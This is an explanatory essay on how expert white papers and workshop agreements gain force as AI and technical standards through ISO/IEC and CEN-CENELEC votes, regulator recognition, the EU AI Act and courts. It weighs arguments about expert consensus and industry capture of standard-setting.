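# How expert workshop papers become working standards for AI, and whether they should

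## What an expert consensus document is and how it gains force

In 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, published a white paper on how to design and test a safe automated car. The next year the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published a technical report on the same subject.

A good deal of technical regulation starts as an expert consensus document, a text that specialists agree on, often at a workshop, and publish as a white paper, an editorial or a position paper. It has no legal authority, and most such documents probably never become binding. But some reappear in a technical standard, on a regulator's list or in a purchase contract, and there they bind manufacturers, hospitals and drivers who had no part in writing them.

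"Consensus" has a looser meaning in a white paper than in a standards body. The experts who sign a white paper agree with one another, but anyone who disagreed could leave before publication, and anyone the organisers left out had no chance to object. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, define consensus more strictly in their joint rulebook, the Directives, as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take every party's view into account. Nobody has a veto, however, and the committee's leadership alone judges whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and the objector can then appeal.

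### The types of document and the votes behind them

Standards bodies publish several kinds of text, and each kind needs a different amount of agreement. In ISO and IEC, the voters are national bodies, one per country. Those that have signed up to work actively on a committee's subject are its P-members (P for participating). The current ISO and IEC rules, which ISO (2026) announced in May, took effect on 5 October 2026. In Europe, the voters are the national members of CEN and, for electrical technology, CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets the voting thresholds.

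| Document | What it is | What it takes to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus document | A text without legal authority from a group of experts | Agreement among its own authors |
| Workshop agreement (ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC) | The text of a workshop, with a standards body as publisher | Agreement among registered participants; no vote of national members |
| Technical report (ISO/IEC) | Information only | Simple majority of P-members voting |
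| Publicly available specification (ISO/IEC) | A quick answer to an urgent market need; may contain requirements; lasts six years at most | Simple majority of P-members voting |
| Technical specification (ISO/IEC) | May contain requirements; for subjects still in development or short of full agreement | Two-thirds of P-members voting |
| International Standard (ISO/IEC) | The full standard | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
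| Technical report (CEN-CENELEC) | Information only | Simple majority of members voting |
| Technical specification (CEN-CENELEC) | May contain requirements; conflicting national standards can stay | Same majority as a European Standard |
| European Standard | Members must adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards | CEN: 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population. CENELEC: a simple majority, plus 71% of weighted votes |
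| Harmonised standard | A European Standard that the European Commission requested to support an EU law | As for a European Standard, with a double count |

The same vote can approve a draft as a technical specification but not as an International Standard. Suppose all 30 P-members of a committee vote and no other country does. Twenty-one vote for the draft and nine vote against it, each with technical comments. The draft has 70% support, which meets the two-thirds requirement for both types of document. But an International Standard also requires that no more than 25% of all votes be negative, and here 30% are. When only P-members vote, an International Standard therefore needs three-quarters support, so a draft with 20, 21 or 22 supporters out of 30 could pass only as a technical specification. The Directives allow the committee to turn to that option if the draft fails as an International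 Standard.

Small procedural details can change the result. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If two of the nine objectors had sent no comments, the tally would be 21 to 7, exactly a quarter against, and the draft would pass as an International Standard. The one-quarter limit applies to all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, so six more votes in favour from such countries would also bring the opposition down to exactly 25%, or 9 of 36.

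CEN and CENELEC distinguish specifications from standards differently. A European technical specification needs the same majority as a European Standard, but members have fewer obligations once it is approved. A European Standard goes through a public enquiry (12 weeks of open comment with a first national vote) and usually an eight-week formal vote. Every member must then normally adopt it word for word and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A technical specification allows conflicting national standards to remain, so a member that would oppose a European Standard may let a specification through.

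For harmonised standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires two counts of votes on work that the Commission has requested, one of all members and one of "Blue-type" members only. If the counts disagree, the Blue-type count decides. CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced special voting for such work from July 2023 to implement an EU rule on the role of national bodies from the European Economic Area.

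Workshop agreements are unusual because they carry a standards body's name without a vote of its national members. In ISO and IEC, workshops are announced at least 90 days ahead, and any organisation can register. The chair decides when the participants have reached consensus, and the text is then published without further review unless somebody appeals within eight weeks. In Europe, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The revised Guide 29* (2024), public consultation is mandatory for a European Standard but only recommended for a workshop agreement. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, points out that the result need not reflect the opinion of all stakeholders. CEN and CENELEC exclude safety matters from workshop agreements. If they apply this exclusion strictly, workshop agreements cannot cover much of what matters in medical robotics and automated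 driving, such as when a machine must stop.

### Four ways a text gains force

First, a standards body can adopt a consensus document. Ordinarily, an entitled proposer, such as a national body or a committee, submits a new project and should supply a first draft or at least an outline. The project starts if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, name experts to do the work. A working group revises the draft, and national bodies comment on it before the enquiry and approval votes. An expert group with a finished white paper has an advantage at the start, though the working group can rewrite every line.

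Shorter routes exist for documents that an outside organisation has already written. An ISO or IEC committee can publish such a document as a publicly available specification. The chair can start that ballot without a prior committee vote, and approval takes a simple majority of P-members. For a full International Standard, the 2026 rules contain a single adoption process, which replaced ISO's older fast-track procedure. The committee must first agree by a two-thirds vote to take up the document. The text then goes straight to the enquiry vote, where members must accept or reject it nearly as written. Comments that can wait are kept for the next revision. If comments show that the text needs changes at once, either the adoption ends or the document moves to the ordinary process, unless the organisation that wrote it has ruled out that second option in advance.

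Adoption alone does not make the text compulsory, but it makes the text available to people who have the power to do so. National institutes may republish an International Standard as their own, and under World Trade Organization rules, governments are generally expected to base technical regulations on relevant International Standards.

A regulator can also give a text force by recognising or citing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, does this under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

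1. The agency examines a standard from an established standards organisation and recognises all of it, part of it or none.
2. It publishes the decision in a public list.
3. A manufacturer can then file a declaration that its device conforms to the recognised standard.
4. The FDA accepts the declaration towards the requirements that the standard covers, though it can still ask for the underlying data.

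The manufacturer may ignore the standard and submit its own evidence instead, but it then has more to explain. The statute covers only the products of standards organisations, so an expert group's white paper cannot go on the list until one of those organisations adopts it. Regulators can also go further and incorporate a standard by reference into a binding regulation, which makes the standard law and departing from it a violation.

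European product law uses a third mechanism, the presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act applies it to high-risk AI systems (those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that screens job applicants) and to general-purpose models. The Commission has so far asked for standards only on the high-risk side. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request that names the legal requirements to cover.
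2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. An annex, the "Z annex", matches each clause of the standard to a provision of the Act.
3. The draft goes through public enquiry and formal vote.
4. The Commission reviews the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

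The legal effect comes from the fourth step, the citation, and not from the standard itself, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A provider that follows a cited standard must still comply with the Act, but the burden of evidence shifts to the authorities, who, according to the European Commission, must then disprove conformity.

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on human oversight, and two firms sell software for screening job applicants. One firm follows the standard. It can show an inspector the clauses it applied and the provisions that the Z annex links them to, and the inspector has to find a reason to doubt the result. The other firm has designed its own oversight arrangements, perhaps better ones. It has broken no rule, but it must defend its approach "line by line", in Bisconti and Galisai's phrase, to an inspector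 who has never seen that approach before. For certain biometric systems, Article 43 also lets a provider assess its own product if it has applied the cited standards in full, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Other providers must bring in an outside assessor.

A cited harmonised standard remains voluntary in law, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) is formally right to class such standards as non-binding texts. But the freedom to depart from one may be of little use to a small company without a legal department. For AI, this is more a forecast than an observation, because the paper found that the sector-specific standards for the AI Act were still missing.

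Some texts cannot carry the presumption, partly because of their wording. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for permission and "can" for a possibility. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, rules out documents that contain only guidance and recommendations. A typical white paper is full of "should", so somebody has to turn its advice into requirements that an assessor can check. Whoever does that has to choose how to interpret the advice.

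A standard may also be unsuitable because it was written for a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 International Standard on how organisations manage AI, passed all its votes. But by the Commission's account, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so a separate European standard has to cover that. According to the JRC, existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals.

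How much a standard's writers decide also depends on how precise the law is. When the European Union (2012) set up the present system in Regulation 1025/2012, its stated aim was for legislation to define the essential requirements precisely, so that standards bodies could not misinterpret them. As Bisconti and Galisai describe them, the AI Act's obligations set outcomes and processes but leave the design open, so the standard's writers have a lot to decide.

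The fourth way is for courts, insurers and buyers to treat a text as the mark of ordinary care, meaning what a reasonably careful firm in that trade would do. This requires no standards body or regulator. After an accident, the injured party's lawyer can use the published text to argue that the defendant should have followed it. US courts generally allow this kind of evidence but do not treat an industry's practice as conclusive, so a firm that follows its industry's text has a better defence but could still be found liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners did not supply them.

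Insurers and buyers give consensus documents force through contracts. An insurer can make a published practice a condition of cover, and a hospital can write it into a tender for surgical robots. A supplier that signs the contract accepts a legal duty to follow the practice, even if the text began as an editorial in a surgical journal. A consensus document can gain force this way unchanged, without an enquiry or a vote, and without anyone having to answer objections.

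The term "de facto standard" applies to this last situation, and only when no law or formal standards vote obliges anyone to follow the specification but people in the field must follow it anyway or lose the sale, the insurance cover or the lawsuit. Adobe's PDF format was a de facto standard until ISO made it an International Standard in 2008. A paper that everyone cites but many ignore does not qualify. Neither does a cited harmonised standard, however hard it is to avoid, because its force comes from a formal vote and a statute.

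### Oversight norms and legitimacy

Many of the AI rules that gain force in these ways are oversight norms, which set how far a person must watch, approve, take over from or stop an automated system. Examples include requirements that a surgeon approve a robot's cutting plan and that a driver take back control when the car signals. Article 14 of the AI Act contains a very general one, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

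A standard has to make that concrete, but the JRC doubts that any standard could list the right measures for every system. The options include technical aids that make a system's decisions easier to understand, user interfaces and staff training. The JRC wants the standard to set out how a provider selects, builds and tests its measures, with results that somebody else can verify. Testing matters because a provider can comply with a rule that requires a stop button even if no operator ever presses it in time. An oversight norm is technically sound only if it works as intended when tested.

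Even a sound norm can impose burdens that engineers have no special authority to assign. A norm that makes the driver supervise the car, for example, requires the driver to pay attention and, quite possibly, to take the blame after a crash. Whether engineers should set such a norm is a question of legitimacy, the right to have one's rules accepted. Political scientists distinguish different kinds of legitimacy.

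Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people a rule binds, or their representatives, a say in it, and output legitimacy comes from the rule solving the problem it addresses. Vivien Schmidt argued in a 2013 article in *Political Studies* that this left out what happens between participation and results. She added "throughput", or process, legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-makers worked competently and openly, answered for what they did and listened to the interests affected.

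A workshop of twenty surgeons and engineers that writes a rule for robotic surgery could score differently on input, process and output. Its input score depends on whether patients, nurses and rival manufacturers took part, its process score on whether the group disclosed its members' financial interests and replied to critics, and its output score on whether the rule prevents injuries. According to Schmidt, a corrupt or secretive process can discredit a decision that had broad participation and good results, but a good process cannot make up for the lack of either. An ISO committee that replies to every comment, as the Directives require, has still not shown that patients had a say or that the rule works in an operating theatre.

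## The view that experts should write the first draft

The main argument for letting specialists write the first draft is that they know the technology and can work fast. In full, it has five premises:

1. People who build a system learn how it fails before regulators do.
2. Rules need a common vocabulary, and specialists have to agree on one first.
3. A small group can write a short text quickly and revise it as the technology changes.
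4. Public consultation and voting come later and remove the group's mistakes.
5. Firms are more likely to follow rules that they find workable.

The European Commission comes close to this position. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It considered the central role of firms reasonable because they are also the main users of the finished standards.

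The Commission also rejected extending its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standards committees. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict. Under such a rule, anyone from a company that provides AI systems would have to leave JTC 21, and the committee would lose their knowledge.

This is a good reason to involve engineers, but they do not see every failure first. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that an AI system may show some of its important properties only after people start using it. The maker of a surgical robot knows what the arm does when a sensor fails, but a theatre nurse may be the first to notice that staff routinely silence the alarm.

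The point about vocabulary is mostly right. Engineers can't set a limit on bias in hiring software until they agree on what bias is. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines such terms. But choosing a definition can settle part of the argument in advance. A 2021 ISO/IEC technical report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. A developer who works from that definition will look for wrong predictions. Software that accurately predicts whom a company would have hired in the past could pass this check, even if it repeats the company's old prejudices.

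Definitions of fairness also differ between countries. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If a firm interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 76%, which is below the threshold. One standards expert told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK.

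### Speed, filtering and take-up

The best evidence for this view is that formal standard-setting is slow. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including writers of AI standards, people in competing organisations, and users of standards in government and business. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and companies update large language models (the systems behind chatbots) much more often. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying to reduce such delays with "zero drafts", preliminary texts developed with a wide range of stakeholders before the formal process begins.

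A workshop can produce a text much faster than a standards committee can, but the text may become harder to revise once a standards body adopts it. Its authors can replace a white paper whenever they like, while the standards body must go through its own procedure to change what it adopted.

The defenders rely on that same procedure to catch mistakes. In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC describe their public enquiry as open to all interested parties through the national members, and the Commission makes its own checks before it cites a standard. The World Trade Organization's 2000 principles for international standards partly support the defenders. Under these principles, standards should respond to market needs and to scientific and technological developments, which is a reason to involve specialists. But the development of a standard should also be open at every stage,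 so a standards body that took over a closed group's text and consulted outsiders only at the end would have trouble meeting the principles.

Consultation also can't remove errors unless a participant can spot them. One of the Oxford interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

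The argument that firms will follow workable rules is strongest where products have to fit together. A railway company that picks a different gauge from its neighbours cannot run trains on their track, so it has its own reasons to follow the standard. Most AI standards deal with harm to other people, and a firm may save money by ignoring such standards. The interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, despite industry's large part in writing them. They also said that several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. In Europe, the presumption of conformity gives firms a stronger motive, but it comes from the law and would apply to a clumsy standard as well as a workable one.

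Roberts and Ziosi recommend a different division of labour. Standards bodies would write general rules for well-understood problems, and faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI security institutes, would write the detailed test methods. Small expert groups would then fill in a framework that a standards body had already set, a more modest job than writing the first draft of the rules. The study covers a single case, fairness in large language models, and they do not present it as representative. They also acknowledge that people who write standards have an interest in their own institution's success.

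### When agreement is evidence

Supporters of expert drafting often treat the group's agreement as a sign that the text is right. The philosopher of medicine Solomon partly agrees in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*. She holds that experts are more likely than non-experts to be correct and that agreement among them can add evidence, but that nobody should equate that agreement with certainty.

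In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks when someone who cannot check a claim may believe it because experts agree. He answers that knowledge has to be the best explanation of their agreement. Luck, a shared bias or a common interest could also explain it, and he proposes three conditions that together make those explanations less likely. A group can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

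The members must use key terms and judge evidence in the same way. Otherwise they may have agreed only on wording. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations conference on population. According to one scholar, its final document won agreement partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to interpretation. Different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the same conclusion, and the group must not have ignored or suppressed contrary evidence.

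Miller's remaining condition is social diversity, which includes differences in employer and financial ties. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study, all of which tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for. The evidence still seems to converge, but the industry's money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

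The number of experts who agree can mislead, as a short calculation shows. Suppose ten engineers agree that drivers can safely take back control of an automated car within eight seconds of a warning, a claim that an outsider had thought as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a dataset on this kind of question gives the right answer four times out of five. If each engineer had used a different dataset, with unrelated errors, each matching result would multiply the odds by four, and ten would bring them to about a million to one in favour.

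But all ten engineers relied on the same simulator study, so nine of the signatures add no evidence, and the chance that the claim is true is only 80%. A second, independent dataset would raise it to 94%.

This is a little unfair to the ten, who may have caught mistakes in the analysis that one reader would miss. But if the study tested only young volunteers who were expecting the warning, the ten couldn't learn how a tired sixty-year-old reacts by discussing it. Ten separate studies wouldn't be fully independent either if they all used the same simulator software.

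Even a large and varied profession can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, the medical consensus was that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. Miller attributes the error's persistence to several unrelated factors that happened to reinforce it, including an influential 1954 paper, a belief that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' interest in selling long-term treatment.

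### The record of medical consensus conferences

From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held conferences on disputed medical questions, and it handled conflicts of interest very differently from the Commission. Under what the NIH called a "court model", specialists presented the evidence, but a separate panel acted as the jury and wrote the statement. The panel's members had no financial or career interest in the topic. According to the NIH, the panel released its draft on the third day, and the final report followed about six weeks later. So organisers can use specialists' knowledge without letting them write the text, and can still work quickly.

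Solomon doubts that these conferences resolved many scientific disputes. According to Fins's (2016) review of her book *Making Medical Knowledge*, she sees them mainly as a way to endorse and spread findings that researchers had already accepted. The NIH held its 1994 conference on the ulcer bacterium, for example, after the specialists had come to agree. In her view, a conference can settle a question only in the short period after there is enough evidence for an answer and before researchers reach one.

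Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014), in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, object that Solomon relies on two detailed examples out of more than 150 conferences. They also ask why an American conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening if the panels only announced what researchers already believed. Solomon attributes such differences to countries' different resources and values. If so, the panels were making policy choices as well as reporting science.

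It is hard to say whether the conferences got their answers right. Solomon wrote in 2007 that nobody had ever assessed their accuracy. In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2014), Stegenga argues that their accuracy usually can't be assessed directly, because people hold these conferences when they have no independent way to find out the truth. He proposes the more modest criteria that a conference should consider all the available evidence ("inclusivity"), judge it by several relevant standards ("evidential complexity") and narrow the disagreement ("constraint").

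One of Stegenga's two cases is a meeting that the Public Health Agency of Canada held in 2006 on how influenza spreads. Virologists, infectious disease physicians, epidemiologists and occupational health experts spent two days discussing whether the virus travels by touch or over long distances through the air. They examined many kinds of evidence and criticised it from several perspectives, but they did not agree. Stegenga concludes that such conferences readily meet his first two criteria but have difficulty with constraint. Two cases are weak evidence for a general claim, but he also argues that a more diverse group finds it harder to agree, which is a reason to expect the pattern.

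This is a problem for the argument from speed. A small group of like-minded engineers can finish a white paper quickly partly because nobody present objects, and by Miller's test that makes their agreement weaker evidence. Organisers can even choose members for their views. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* treats this practice as a major danger in medicine, especially where nobody has reviewed the evidence systematically.

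### Agreeing to sign

A more basic objection is that these meetings produce statements that people will sign, which may differ from what is true or even from what they believe. One example is Stegenga's other case, a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in the 1950s. Their estimates of the danger from radiation differed by a factor of more than a thousand, yet they reported "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". According to the historian John Beatty, whose research Miller and Stegenga both use, the geneticists feared that physicists would take over the subject if the panel looked divided, and thought that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

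Miller holds that a group reaches consensus when its members agree to let a statement stand as the group's position, even if some of them privately doubt it.

Defenders can reply that a common position is useful even while the facts are unsettled. Laboratories that measure how fast drivers take back control need to start the clock at the same moment. They could start it at the warning sound or the warning light, but agreeing on one matters more than which one they choose. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel offer some support for this view by distinguishing "academic consensus", which experts reach among themselves, from "interface consensus", which connects science with the rest of society. A text could help build an interface consensus without adding to scientific knowledge. But Kosolosky and Van Bouwel expect an interface consensus to include people other than scientists, such as laypeople and government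 representatives, and many engineering workshops don't include them.

The reply works well for definitions and test procedures, where several choices would do, but badly for safety limits. If carmakers all agree to allow drivers eight seconds and many drivers need twelve, every car will have the same mistake.

A group can at least avoid misleading its readers by publishing its disagreements. Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argue that members should let a position stand only if they judge the discussion good enough. They think a minority that lost the argument but says it got a fair hearing gives outsiders more reason for confidence than a show of unanimity. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel doubt that many minorities will give in so readily.

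## The view that established firms write the rules for themselves

The Commission defends the large role of companies in AI standards as a source of expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, treats the same role as a conflict of interest. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards and searched social media for members of JTC 21. More than half of the members it found worked for companies or consultancies.

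The group objects above all to what the committee gets to decide. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act's standards also have to protect fundamental rights, so somebody must decide how much bias a hiring program may show. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the group that industry had succeeded in "turning a social issue into a technical one". Shrishak said that a company can follow every step of a standard on bias and its product may still do harm.

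The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of this view in 1971. His central idea was that an industry acquires its own regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). His examples included state weight limits for lorries and occupational licences.

The theory depends on each firm having far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers €2 each a year and earns five firms €4 million each. The customers together lose as much as the firms gain, but no customer will spend a week fighting over €2, while each firm can sensibly pay a full-time specialist to defend the rule.

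### Who wins in private standards bodies

While Stigler wrote about the state, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli studied private rule-makers, including ISO and IEC, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). These organisations keep few records, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and held over 200 interviews, as they explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). They concluded that standard-setting is a political process conducted in technical language, in which governments play little part. By their account, a country's firms do well if they learn early what is on the agenda and then present a shared position, and the country's economic power does not decide the outcome.

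In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) report on their 2001–2002 survey about product standards, which covered standards managers and technical experts at manufacturing firms in several industries and five countries. Among the American firms, 87% expected standards to move increasingly to the international level, as did 95% of the European firms (1,195 answers). The vast majority of Europeans also wanted standards to be developed "first and foremost" internationally, while the Americans split almost evenly (1,116 answers).

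Büthe and Mattli explain the difference by how well each side's institutions fit the international ones. European standards bodies pass on news early and combine their members' interests into one position. American bodies do this badly for products but well for financial reporting, where American interests tend to prevail.

This is better evidence about which firms win than about whether the public loses, because the respondents were all firms. It also counts against a crude version of the theory, in which the biggest companies from the biggest economy always get their way. But it supports the critics on timing. A company that helps write a white paper knows about a possible standard before the standards body opens a project. Büthe and Mattli add that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards organisations, so the public often has nobody there to hear about a possible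 standard.

### How firms can steer a text

The first draft is the most obvious opportunity for established firms to shape a standard. According to Shrishak, drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that JTC 21 sometimes started from existing work by ISO and IEC. One expert who sat on both the international and the European committee said that the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let firms weigh human rights against profit. The expert said that nobody had challenged the definition internationally until the European work began.

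The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that does not match the AI Act, shows how far this advantage goes. A Microsoft employee edited the international text and then became the European editor for the same subject. The same expert described "a big push" from large American technology companies to adopt the standard for the Act. The European experts refused to adopt it whole and agreed to review it line by line. The companies with a finished text did not get what they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

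In the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Some interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments would become the starting point for regulation. The count reflects how many experts thought the channel important, not how well it works, and the researchers did not choose their interviewees at random.

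Cost keeps many critics from taking part. National standards bodies charge membership fees, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. A multinational, by contrast, can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

Influence over a standard may depend less on formal membership than on time spent working on it. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. On a committee like that, a firm that pays for one full-time writer could have more influence than a dozen members who only read the drafts.

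It is hard to tell whose interests consultants are paid to represent. They do not have to declare this publicly, and participants at JTC 21 meetings hear only a speaker's name and country. Some of the group's sources suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Company employees' affiliations can also be unclear. One expert described people from seven countries whose very similar opinions suggested a broad consensus, until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. By Miller's reasoning about shared interests, those seven opinions are worth about as much as one. The story comes from a single anonymous source, although a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC had seen something similar.

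A norm can also favour established firms by describing what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation, which saves them new spending and forces competitors to match them. Büthe and Mattli give an example from Japan. At the request of the country's young ski industry, a product safety association adopted design specifications in 1986 that no foreign manufacturer met, officially because Japanese snow was "different".

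A standard can put newcomers at a disadvantage even if the tests it requires are excellent. If every maker of surgical robots had to run a test laboratory at €2 million a year, an established firm that sells 1,000 robots a year would pay €2,000 per robot, and it might have had the laboratory anyway. A newcomer that sells 20 would pay €100,000 per robot, fifty times as much.

The last mechanism works without pressure. Experts who spend years among an industry's engineers may come to see its problems as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". For example, a committee of surgical robot engineers might classify most accidents as surgeons' mistakes and never consider redesigning the controls. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small circle of researchers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with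 the AI company DeepMind, and learning that a large percentage had.

That is suggestive but hard to interpret. People who have worked at an AI company may share its opinions because they absorbed them there, or because they saw evidence that outsiders lack.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to grow friendlier to the railways with age. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but it is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted this.

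They define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
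3. Deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to show that established firms wrote the rules for themselves. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose written into a statute is one possible measure of the public interest. This helps with the AI Act, whose stated purpose includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

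Suppose a committee of 20 people, 14 of them from manufacturers, has to decide how quickly a surgical robot must stop after the surgeon releases a pedal. Suppose also that a law defines the public interest, since the share of seats does not, and asks for the limit that leads to the fewest injuries. An early draft allows 50 milliseconds, in which a tool moving at 20 millimetres per second travels one millimetre. If the committee approves that draft and tests support it, the standard has not shifted away from the public interest, even though companies hold 70% of the seats.

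Suppose that the final text allows 200 milliseconds, so that the tool travels four millimetres. The longer limit could serve patients if trials had shown that the tighter one caused false stops in the middle of a cut. If the trials show only that the longer limit causes more injuries, the policy has shifted away from the public interest, but somebody must still find out why. The surgeons on the committee may have disliked abrupt stops and persuaded the other members. Or the minutes may show that three manufacturers, whose robots need 180 milliseconds, proposed the change and threatened to vote down anything stricter.

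Only the last version is capture, even though companies hold the same share of seats in all of them. A high share is a good reason to look at the minutes, but a low share doesn't rule out capture, since a single company employee drafting the text could have changed the number.

Even proven capture would not always be a reason to scrap the rule. Carpenter and Moss call it "weak capture" when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than with no rule. The 200-millisecond limit would be an example if some robots on the market took half a second to stop.

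By this test, the evidence on AI is mostly of attempts at capture. Industry pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, but the shift did not follow. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about its influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, collected 100 news articles published around four political events, including the negotiations on the AI Act, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. The cases document a lot of lobbying and worse, but fitting a pattern of capture does not show that a case changed a rule.

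The test is demanding, and its designers admit that it may miss real cases. It is also hard to apply to expert documents, for two reasons. First, a white paper may be the first text on its subject, so a critic has no earlier policy to compare it with and must use something else, such as the aim of a law or a draft by an independent group. Second, the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting, and a critic who can't name the participants will struggle to prove what they did there.

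Critics have interests too. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) covers 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents. It found that interest groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when given the same definition of capture, and that groups that had lost were more likely to say it had.

### When industry wants strict rules

Defenders of industry's role point out that companies sometimes ask for demanding rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought some AI companies sincerely put public health and safety first. *Regulatory capture and quality* offers a theoretical defence, using a mathematical model in which the chance to influence a regulator gives an industry a reason to produce useful information. In this model, a regulator whom nobody can influence is not generally the best choice, because the industry has less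 reason to share what it knows.

The critics answer that a strict rule can shut out newcomers. This was the older worry, and Stigler's followers expected established firms to seek regulation for that purpose. The economist Kip Viscusi saw an example in the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. He wrote in 1992 that the large firms stopped calling for changes once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss doubt this explanation. They argue that the rule could have lasted because American institutions make policy hard to change, or because the public liked it.

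This theory may be impossible to disprove. If a weak rule is taken as evidence that industry has escaped regulation, and a strict one as evidence that it has excluded its rivals, then any rule is evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll argued similarly that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a group that gained will find one.

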